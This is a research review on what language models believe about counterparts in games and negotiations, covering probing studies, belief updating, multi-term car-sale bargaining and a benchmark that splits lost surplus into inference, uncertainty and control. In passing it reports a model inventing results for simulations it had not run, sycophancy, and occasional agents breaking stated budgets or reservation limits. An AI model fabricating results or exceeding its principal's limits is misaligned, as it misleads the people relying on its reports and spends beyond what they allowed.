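Much of that loss may have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. In a sample game from the paper, the model gets 4.2 or 4.4 points for playing A and 9.6 or 7.9 for playing B, depending on the opponent's move, so B is always better. The payoffs were independent random draws, so about half of the games should have an action that is better whatever the opponent does. A gain in 95% of games therefore has to include at least roughly nine in ten of these games, where the right choice required no belief about the opponent.

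The letters also affected the models' choices. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. The bias toward A persisted even when the prompt listed A second.

To test whether the decoded beliefs influence play, Sobotka and colleagues steered the model by shifting its activations along the probe's direction for a certain kind of opponent. They then compared the model's play with how it played when it really faced such an opponent. In the matrix games, steering brought the two closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did no better than chance. It also had little effect in The Chameleon, where it relied on the same untrained method that had performed poorly at decoding the secret word.

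They also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' actions far more than leaving the belief implicit, and it reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. Stating the belief should have helped more if the only problem had been that it was hard to reach inside the model. The models still had to weight two payoffs by two probabilities for each action and compare the totals, without writing anything down, because the prompt told them to reply with a single letter.

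Better play did not always require a better belief about the opponent's type, either. When Sobotka and colleagues supplied the payoffs in all three versions of the type game, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the three-step version, where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. They suggest that Llama may have worked directly from the payoffs and past moves, without identifying the type.

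### Whether the probe does the inference

The probe is trained to predict the true answers, so it might be inferring them itself from moves and payoffs that the activations merely carry over from the prompt. To check this for Llama in the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor directly on the moves and payoffs. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better. A weighted sum of moves and payoffs can't produce either answer, so the model must have done part of the inference.

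The raw predictor was almost as accurate as the probe for the opponent's strategy. This is unsurprising, because the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A is already a good estimate of that strategy. The 95% result depends on this same variable, so on its own it shows that the prompt contained enough information for better play, but is weak evidence that the model had inferred the strategy. The models also failed to act well on the beliefs they stated, and because this finding involved no probe, it strengthens the case for a belief-action gap.

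The objection might still hold, because a large network combines its inputs in so many nonlinear ways that a linear probe could assemble an answer the network never computed. Results from different layers count against this. Activations in the early layers barely helped identify the opponent's type. In Llama, the type became much easier to decode at around layer 30, and the model's coming action became easier to predict at layers 35 to 40. This suggests that the model forms an estimate before choosing, although the timing alone does not prove that it uses the estimate. The comparison with raw observations also did not cover poker or The Chameleon.

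### Whether to call it a belief

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe can recover at the moment of choice. They do not claim that this estimate is a belief in the sense used by philosophers or cognitive scientists, or that the model uses it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar dispute over a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the position of the pieces from the model's activations, but at first only with nonlinear probes. A skeptic could argue that information may be recoverable from a system that doesn't explicitly represent it, much as a meteorologist can find a jet stream in a climate model. Linear probes later succeeded too, which made the skeptical reading less plausible.

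*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a reported belief should contain everything the agent knows that bears on its decision, and the agent's actions should shift systematically as the belief changes. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but the ones it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest. Its diagnoses then reflect knowledge that it left out of its 30% estimate. In four medical tasks, every model tested had some unreported knowledge of this kind. Taking the model's action into account improved predictions of the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

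Yamin and colleagues also warn that a probe trained on correct answers brings in outside information, which makes it harder to treat the probe's output as the model's own belief. By their standard, the estimates decoded in the game study only partly qualify as beliefs, because steering them had a limited and unreliable effect on play. It would be safer to call these estimates "decodable information".

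Sobotka and colleagues reply that if the model acts on some other, less accurate representation, it is still failing to use good information it has. This is fair, but the right fix depends on the kind of failure. An agent that holds a belief and miscalculates needs help with the calculation, while one that never uses the decodable estimate needs access to it.

Asking the strongest models directly may be enough to learn what they believe. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tested whether a single number representing a model's degree of belief could predict its answers. The number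 predicted answers well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and less well for weaker ones. For the best models, the probability given in answer to one direct question had more than 90% of that number's predictive power.

### Belief updating in newer models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of stated beliefs on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed models whose activations they could not examine. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before they answered, which made their beliefs more accurate in almost every test. Both also did better on the two-step inference than on the one-step version, perhaps because the colored rounds gave them more evidence. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, became less accurate with each added step, as the older models had. All three became less Bayesian over repeated rounds, but the two reasoning models did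 so more slowly.

The belief-action gap was also smaller. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from acting optimally on its own stated belief in only 8.5% of trials, compared with 28.1% in games with three actions.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested belief updating in a task with no other players. A model had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments with known probabilities. Without written reasoning, every model gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent after a few experiments. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, matched the ideal agent. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up results for simulations it had not run, but it matched the ideal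 agent once it could run code.

Much of the poor updating is probably a general reasoning limit, because it also appears when there is no other player and shrinks when the model has room to calculate. The tendency to settle too early on the first piece of evidence also appears outside games. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports that, in a visual reasoning test, the small, older Qwen2.5-7B was more than 70% confident after one piece of evidence in 46% of runs, compared with 13% for the larger, newer Qwen3.5-122B.

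A model that updates its beliefs well within one conversation may still be inconsistent across several. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that would guarantee a model a loss if it accepted them at its own stated odds. For example, a model that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. When models judged related events in separate chats, more than half of the 30 scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of error. When they judged the events in a single chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. A firm that uses separate chats to deal with the same seller should not expect its agent's judgments to agree across them.

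### Opponents that react

In the matrix games, the opponent ignored the model's moves, but a real counterpart usually responds to them, which makes its type harder to infer. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed kinds of opponent. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The model saw only the last ten rounds.

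Reasoning raised the model's accuracy in identifying an opponent that always cooperated from 2% to 88%. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and the probability of choosing the best action, cooperating, fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

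Some of these errors occurred because the model's own defections had removed the evidence it needed to identify its opponent. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, so no inference from those rounds can tell the two apart.

The model could have cooperated again to find out whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round each time, so continuing to defect would earn an expected total of about 3.3 points. Returning to cooperation against tit-for-tat would earn an expected 7, with 0 in the first round and 3 in each later one. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating for two rounds as a test would lose about 1.7 points compared with defecting. If these are the only two possibilities, the test is worthwhile for a player who thinks the chance of facing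 tit-for-tat is at least one in three.

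## Using a counterpart's preferences in bargaining

The hidden fact in the last section's games was an opponent's strategy, card or role. In a business deal, it is often the other side's priorities, because most contracts have several terms and the parties rarely rank them the same way.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have agreed on a price of 85, with delivery in a month and payment in 90 days. Delivery this week would be worth 12 to the buyer and would cost the seller 4. Payment on delivery would be worth 10 to the seller and would cost the buyer 3. If the seller agrees to deliver this week and the buyer agrees to pay on delivery, the buyer gains 9 and the seller 6. Meeting halfway on both terms would bring them about half as much, 4.5 and 3. Negotiation researchers call this exchange logrolling, in which each side concedes a term it values less in return for one it values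 more.

Knowing the counterpart's priorities helps an agent find such a trade and claim more of the gain. A seller who knows how badly the buyer needs the machine this week could ask for payment on delivery and another 5 on the price. The buyer would still be 4 better off, and the seller would gain 11.

That risk gives people a reason to keep their priorities to themselves, as the buyer did with the urgent deadline. People also miss easier opportunities, where both sides want the same outcome on an issue. Yang and Nyarko cite Thompson and Hrebec's meta-analysis of 32 studies, which found that the parties failed to agree on such an outcome in about one deal in five.

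### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models can use a counterpart's priorities once they know them. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 open-weight model from Alibaba, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025.

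In each trial, the researchers drew random weights for how much each agent cared about each feature of the contract. An agent's utility was the weighted sum

U(x) = θ · φ(x),

where φ(x) describes the contract in numbers between 0 and 1 and θ holds the agent's private weights. The researchers then rescaled utility so that 1 was the agent's ideal contract and 0 the worst one its limits allowed. The worst contract also served as the walk-away point, so neither side could gain by refusing a deal within its limits.

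Some agents also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each of the four conditions had 100 trials.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

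Giving the seller a list of the buyer's preferences raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's prompt was the same whether or not the seller had the list, and the seller could have ignored the list and bargained as before. A perfect reasoner in the seller's position should therefore have done no worse on average with the list.

The seller's loss is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The averages also appear to cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed when the seller had the list. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the buyer's average hardly changes (0.57 without the list and 0.56 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Some informed sellers may have held out for better terms and lost the deal, which would leave the more generous sellers in the average.

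With DeepSeek-R1 the failure rate barely changed, and the buyer's utility again rose by 0.070 when only the seller had the list. The seller's utility fell by 0.016, which is well within the range expected by chance. The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that the information did not help the seller than the conclusion that it did harm.

### Concessions without a return

The informed agents' reasoning reflected the preferences they had been given. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's claims about its counterpart from its written reasoning. A claim counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted features and the direction the counterpart preferred. Accuracy for informed buyers passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. In one trial, before anyone had made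 an offer, a buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan but cared little about the trade-in or the down payment, so the buyer could bargain harder on those. Because the preferences were in the prompt, these results are more evidence of reading comprehension than of inference, although agents without the list also beat chance.

To see what agents did with this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the agent's previous one. The first measure, concession, is how far the offer moved toward what the agent believed the counterpart wanted:

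c = Σ max(0, d × Δ).

The sum runs over the features of the counterpart's preferences that the agent mentioned in its reasoning. For each one, Δ is the change in the offer, and d is +1 if the agent thought the counterpart wanted more of it and −1 if less. The second measure, own gain, is how far the same revision moved the agent's own K most important features in the direction it preferred:

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ.

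Suppose a seller cuts the price by 0.2 of the price range because it believes the buyer wants a lower one. Its concession is 0.2. If price is among its three most important features and the other two do not change, its own gain is −0.2/3, or about −0.07. If it also lowers the trade-in value, another of its priorities, by 0.3, its own gain becomes about +0.03. A good negotiator would make more revisions like the second.

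When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the list of its counterpart's preferences, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. The matrix and card games show a similar gap between belief and action, but here it appears over a long conversation.

These measures make agents look somewhat worse than they are. A buyer and a seller always disagree about price, so if price is one of an agent's priorities, any concession on it lowers the agent's own gain. The counterpart may also reward a concession in its next offer, which the measures leave out.

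The final contracts provide stronger evidence. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the contract included the buyer's choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a better price in return. On average, the price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave up its preference instead.

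### The pull of the first offer

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much price mattered to either agent. This is anchoring, the tendency of later numbers to stay close to the first.

First offers influence people too. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) describes an experiment in which an aggressive opening offer made disagreement more likely but led to a better outcome when the parties did agree. A first offer can also indicate what the other side will accept, so it is reasonable to give it some weight.

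A language model's opening price may have little to do with the agent's situation. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that models' opening prices clustered at round numbers such as 50, whatever the seller's costs, and that final prices stayed close to them. If an agent opens with an arbitrary number and settles near it, its principal's preferences may have little effect on the negotiation.

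Nobody randomised the opening prices in the car sale, so both the first and the final price may reflect what the model considers a normal price for a sedan. An older experiment in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) comes closer to showing that opening prices affect final prices. When a GPT-4o seller used an opening anchor, the agreed price rose, yet the GPT-4o buyer was more satisfied than without the anchor in 32 of 50 cases. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and the GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400. When the buyer was o1, an early reasoning model, the price was $1,950.

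### A required plan before each offer

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix this by requiring both agents, before every offer, to name a feature to concede and one to demand in return, and to combine them in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

The researchers measured efficiency by a contract's distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient one, which cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. Among informed agents, the plan made no real difference to this distance, which was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. With DeepSeek-R1, that share rose from 11% to 13%, and efficiency again changed little.

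The rise in failures may be noise. Agents had neither the list nor the plan in one condition of this experiment and in the first condition of the earlier one. The failure rate under those same conditions was 5% in one experiment and 13% in the other, a bigger difference than the 7 points between agents with and without the plan. The finding that efficiency did not improve is more reliable, because it held for both models and for agents with and without the list.

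One exchange suggests why the plan didn't help. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller, following its own plan, offered to include the accessories if the trade-in value went back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller ignored the buyer's offer and reopened the trade-in value, which the buyer had just tried to settle. The template required agents to propose a new package every turn, but not to respond to the previous one.

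The list of priorities improved efficiency more than the plan did. Giving the list to both agents reduced the distance from 0.084 to 0.053. So the agents could use the list to find better contracts, even though the side that had it did not reliably get more for itself.

### Soft prompts, soft training or poor planning

The prompts told informed agents to treat the counterpart's critical items as leverage, never to give concessions away for free, and to leave the other side just enough to accept. But the same prompts also said that making a deal was important and that reasonable offers deserved serious consideration, and from turn 16 they told both sides to converge. These mixed instructions could partly explain why the agents didn't bargain harder. They don't explain why Qwen's sellers conceded more than its buyers, because both roles had the same general instructions.

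Cosentino and colleagues instead favor the explanation that the models cannot plan a series of linked concessions over many turns. The clash over the trade-in fits this. However, the same weakness appears in bargaining over price alone, where there are no trades across issues to plan. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents play up to six rounds of Chatterjee and Samuelson's split-the-difference game. In some trials, only one side knew the other's reservation value. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus, but with all five models it got less than half. As informed sellers, Claude Opus 4.7 got 28% of the surplus and GPT-5.5 got 41%.

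The uninformed agents did well partly because they did not know the other side's limit. About two thirds of the time, they opened with a price the other side could not have accepted. The informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more than when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since an agent that doesn't know the other's limit behaves as if committed to a tough position.

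This suggests that the models tend to accommodate their counterparts, which they may have learned to do in training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* attributed similarly soft bargaining by sellers to training on human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. It traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, mainly to earlier stages of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and then from example answers. This evidence is indirect, though, because agreeing with a user is different from conceding to a counterpart.

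If accommodation is learned, further training should be able to undo it. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms and rewarded them only for their own utility. In the two larger models, at least three quarters of the improvement came from terms such as price, on which the two sides always disagree. With the lower of two training rates, around nine tenths of the seller's gain came from the buyer's share. The sellers had mostly learned to take more, and only secondarily to find better trades. This fits the accommodation explanation, but training on whole negotiations could also have improved their planning.

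### Tests on newer models

Newer models can be very unaccommodating. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, from 2025's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pairs of agents traded two resources, and each agent started with plenty of the one its counterpart preferred. In one condition both agents saw which resource the other valued more, and in another they also saw the exact values. Each agent was told in its prompt that its sole objective was its own utility.

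Knowing a counterpart's exact values made several models greedier. The measure was the number of counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain while reducing both the counterpart's gain and the total. In markets that gave the agent moving second more room for such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol went from making 0.63 per negotiation to 1.50. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum available total, and the first agent's fell by over 22. Across all markets, GPT-6 Sol pairs achieved 98% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings and 91% when they knew the exact values.

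Other models benefited from the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 pairs went from 72% to 86%, mainly because they found better trades. With ten resources instead of two, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models, because good trades were harder to find from rankings alone.

Erdogan and colleagues informed only one side in separate tests of price bargaining and auctions. In the auctions, run with four of the models, either side got a larger share when it was the one given exact values. In the shortest price negotiations, the first agent made the only offer. When the seller made it, all ten models earned more in that role if they alone knew the buyer's value than if both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, the information rarely helped the seller. A seller that can only accept or refuse needs to know only its own cost, so this result does not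 indicate a weakness in the models.

These results conflict with those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Newer training can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 are older than the GPT models in the other study, and they too earned more as informed sellers. The instructions differed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave a typical seller a persona that aimed for a modest profit, while Erdogan and colleagues told their price negotiators that agreement and fairness earned no extra reward. The rules differed too, since a buyer who can only accept or refuse cannot open with a tough price. Running the same models under both sets of instructions and rules would show which mattered more. The ideal setting would be the ten-term car sale with only one side informed, which no published test seems to have tried on the newest models.

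## Tracing lost value to inference, uncertainty or action

Suppose the machine sells for 95, which leaves the buyer only 5 of the surplus of 30. If both sides are language models, the price does not show which of them caused this. The buyer may have conceded too early, or the seller may have been unwilling to go below 94. An experimenter would need to know how the seller would have answered a firmer offer, but nobody can work that out from a language model's weights. Rerunning the sale with a different model as the seller changes the price for reasons unrelated to the buyer. The conflicting results on informed sellers are hard to interpret partly because each seller's share also depended on how the buying model behaved.

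*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the counterpart is a program that follows fixed probabilistic rules instead of a second language model. No person or model judges the results. The experimenters know the counterpart's type and rules, so they can calculate how it would respond to any offer and how well an agent could have done against it.

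### The counterpart's rules

The agent and the program bargain over a single price between 0 and 100 for up to ten rounds. The program's type has three parts: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent knows its own reservation value but sees only the program's prices and messages. After each offer from the agent, the program goes through these steps:

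1. It accepts or declines. It never accepts a price worse than its reservation value. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept if the price is good, if it is urgent or if the deadline is near.
2. If it declines, it may walk away, but only from the fifth round on, and only if the offer was worse than its reservation value.
3. If it stays, it makes a counteroffer, moving part of the way from its last price toward its reservation value.
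4. GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with the decision. The program has already set the price, so the wording cannot change it.

If the program's last price was p and its reservation value is r, its next price is

p − λ(p − r) + noise.

The fraction λ is 0.12 plus 0.28 times the urgency, with 0.10 added for a conciliatory stance or subtracted for an aggressive one. It also shrinks if the agent has been conceding quickly, and it shrinks most when the stance is aggressive.

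Suppose the program is selling the machine with a reservation value of 70, an urgency of 0.5 and a last price of 90. If the buyer has not conceded, a neutral seller has a λ of 0.26 and, ignoring noise, asks for 84.80 next and then 80.95. A conciliatory seller's next price would be 82.80, and an aggressive seller's would be 86.80. A large cut is therefore evidence of a conciliatory stance, but it could also come from high urgency or a low reservation value.

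Knowing the counterpart's stance can help the agent, because firmness works better on some types than on others. Suppose the buyer offers 80 in each of the first five rounds. Under the settings for the least reactive counterparts, a conciliatory seller accepts the fifth offer with probability 0.71, a neutral one with probability 0.63 and an aggressive one with probability 0.50.

### Episodes and measures

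In two thirds of the episodes a deal is feasible, meaning that some price suits both sides. In half of these, the counterpart has unusually high urgency. In the other third of the episodes no deal is feasible, and the agent should walk away.

The program also comes in six families, which differ in how strongly it reacts to the agent's offers and how much its messages reveal. The agent does not know which family it faces.

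| Family | How it bargains | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly according to its own type | Reflect its stance |
| Taciturn | Like Candid | Always neutral and noncommittal |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's recent offers | Reflect its stance |
| Strategic | Like Expressive | Always neutral and noncommittal |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with very noisy prices | Reflect its stance only loosely |
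| Adversarial | Punishes quick concessions; aggressive in about 80% of episodes | Always negative and pressing |

Each agent plays 100 episodes of each of the three kinds against each family, for a total of 1,800. It buys in half the episodes and sells in the rest, and each side opens equally often. Every agent faces the same types and reservation values.

The main measure is surplus efficiency, the share of the surplus that the agent gets in feasible episodes, with 0 for a failed negotiation. A buyer who pays 82 for the machine gains 18 out of 30 and scores 0.6. Surplus efficiency equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals, and these two factors distinguish agents that lose deals from agents that make poor ones. Agents also report their beliefs about the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and stance. The belief error is the average of their errors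 on these three, so a perfect report scores 0.

### Results for 13 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models that were at or near the frontier in May 2026, and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They also ran three fixed rules that do not use messages and that, with each offer, concede a set percentage of the remaining distance to their own reservation value. The table shows seven of the models and the best fixed rule.

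| Agent | Surplus efficiency | Feasible deals closed | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | none reported |

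Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, so the agreement rate hardly distinguishes them. Doubao closed the most deals but got the second-lowest surplus. All three fixed rules beat GPT-4o-mini.

The transcripts show how the best and worst results came about. In one episode, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling with a reservation value of 49.6 to a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. It opened at 88, then lowered its price to 83 and finally to 79, which the buyer accepted. This gave Claude 89% of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini had a reservation value of 30.9 and a buyer who would pay up to 51.6, but it opened at 90 and ended the talks after a single counteroffer, even though any price between those two limits would have benefited both sides.

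Twelve of the 13 models got a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers. In the ten-term car sale, by contrast, sellers bargained less firmly than buyers, so weak bargaining by sellers does not seem to be a general trait of language models.

These models rarely broke explicit limits. Seven of the 13 never made or accepted an offer worse than their own reservation value. Qwen3.6-Plus made or accepted such offers most often, in about 2% of episodes. It was also the only model to close a deal when none was feasible, which it did once in 600 episodes. Overspending a stated budget, as some agents did in the 2025 experiment on consumer products, is therefore a much smaller problem here than getting a poor price within the budget.

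### The cost of reading messages

Candid and Taciturn counterparts set prices by the same rules and differ only in their messages. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic counterparts. All 13 models got less surplus from the two families whose messages reflect the counterpart's stance, even though an agent that understood those messages should do better with them, and one that could not use them could ignore them. The difference ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was larger than chance would easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle.

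The results for the fixed rules cast some doubt on the size of this penalty. These rules don't use the messages, yet two of the three also scored lower against the families with informative messages, by about 0.03 and 0.04. The random types and reservation values differed between families but were the same for every agent, so an unfavorable draw could have lowered all 13 scores together. That possibility makes the agreement among the models weaker evidence for the penalty.

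Removing the messages is a better test because nothing else has to change. On matched episodes, GPT-5 scored 0.558 without messages and 0.522 with them. In other runs, removing messages raised Grok 4.20's score by 0.042 and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.036, though Claude's gain fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without messages in one experiment and slightly worse in the other. The stronger models probably lose a few percent of the surplus when they use messages.

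### Beliefs that do not improve

The frontier models' belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, even though it should have fallen as they gained evidence about their counterparts. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied also responded less to new evidence as their games went on.

Stance was the hardest part of the type to judge. Always giving each of the three stances a probability of one third would produce an error of 0.333. The ten models covered in the detailed results had errors between 0.324 and 0.364, so their estimates were about as accurate as that uniform guess.

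Poor updating may be only part of the explanation. The prompt included only the last six rounds, so in a long negotiation the agent no longer saw the earliest evidence. Many negotiations also ended within a few rounds, and those that lasted longer may have involved counterparts that were harder to read.

Lower belief error did not reliably go with a better price. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth in surplus efficiency. Accurate knowledge of a counterpart's priorities also helped little in the car sale.

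### Splitting the gap into three parts

To find out where the value goes, Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of each negotiation:

- The agent plays as usual and has to infer the counterpart's type.
- In each round, the agent also receives a summary of the correct posterior, the belief that a perfect Bayesian would hold given the same history. It includes the expected reservation value with a 90% range, the expected urgency and the probability of each stance.
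- The agent receives the counterpart's true type.
- An oracle, a policy computed from the program's rules, plays instead of the agent.

If U is the average gain in each version, the agent's total shortfall splits as follows:

U(oracle) − U(agent) = [U(posterior) − U(agent)] + [U(true type) − U(posterior)] + [U(oracle) − U(true type)].

The terms on the right measure the value lost to inference, uncertainty and control. The inference term is what the agent would gain from having the correct belief about the type, and the uncertainty term is what it would gain beyond that from knowing the type. The control term is what it would still lose even if it knew the type.

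For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares of lost value were 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% control. If Claude gained an average of 12 per deal and the oracle gained 22, the gap would be 10. Claude would gain 13.8 with the correct posterior and 19.1 with the seller's true type. The remaining 2.9 would be lost because Claude played worse than the oracle even with the true type.

Other models lost value in different places. Where the paper's text does not state a figure in the table, we calculated it from the other shares, since they must add up to 100%.

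| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

A share can be negative because it measures the effect of a change to the prompt, which can lower performance. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct posterior. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the oracle once it knew the counterpart's type, so its gain from certainty was larger than the whole original gap.

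An agent with poor beliefs can still show a small inference share if it cannot use better ones. For example, when Sobotka and colleagues wrote decoded beliefs into the prompt, payoffs did not consistently rise. Control comes last in the sequence, so an agent that plays badly whatever it knows will show a large control share even if its inference is also poor, as may be true of GPT-4o-mini, whose control share is 98%.

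### Why the bottleneck differs

A further experiment gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of information about the counterpart, whose messages were switched off. Each row includes the information from the row above and adds more.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The program's rules | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| The counterpart's family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
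| Its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Its reservation value | 0.967 | 0.182 |

The reservation value matters far more than anything else because of the program's rules for accepting offers and walking away. A neutral seller of middling urgency in the Candid, Taciturn, Expressive or Strategic family accepts an offer exactly at its reservation value with a probability of about 0.30 in the first round and 0.62 in the tenth. It never walks away from such an offer. A buyer who knows this value can offer it every round and will almost certainly get the machine at that price.

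GPT-5 could do something like this, but GPT-4o-mini could not. Even when given the reservation value, GPT-4o-mini failed to close about four in ten feasible deals, and it got only 31% of the surplus in the deals it closed. In the main test, whenever it failed to close a feasible deal, it had ended the talks itself. Its main problem is therefore control, since more information doesn't help an agent that leaves after one counteroffer.

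Claude Opus 4.7 closed nearly all its deals and made excellent use of the seller's true type when given it. Without the true type, the agent had to decide how long to hold out without knowing the seller's limit. Giving it the correct posterior hardly helped, because it still had only a range of likely reservation values and had to weigh a better price against the risk of losing the deal.

### What the oracle knows

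The paper is inconsistent about what the oracle knows, so it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.7 lost value only because it lacked information that no agent could have had.

According to the technical description, the oracle knows the program's rules, the settings of each family and the odds of each type, but not the counterpart's actual type. It starts from those odds, updates them by Bayes' rule and plans backward from the last round to find the offer with the highest expected gain. Its one advantage over any real agent is that it directly sees whether the program has chosen a positive or negative tone and a conceding or pressing posture, which an agent has to infer from the message. But elsewhere the paper calls the same policy a full-information oracle, which suggests that it does know the type.

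The scores fit the technical description better. Claude Opus 4.6's surplus efficiency of 0.694 was 76.3% of the oracle's, which puts the oracle at about 0.91. GPT-5 reached 0.967 when given the type, and an oracle given the type should have done at least as well. When a model beats the oracle, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to rounding, because the oracle plans with a limited grid of prices and types. Rounding may contribute, but an oracle that wasn't given the type would also score lower.

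If the oracle doesn't know the type, it gets about 0.91 despite its uncertainty, so the "uncertainty" share doesn't measure unavoidable loss. Better play could then have recovered most of what Claude Opus 4.7 lost, at least for a player who knew the program's rules. If the oracle does know the type, there is an unknown part of the gap that no agent could close if it had to infer the type.

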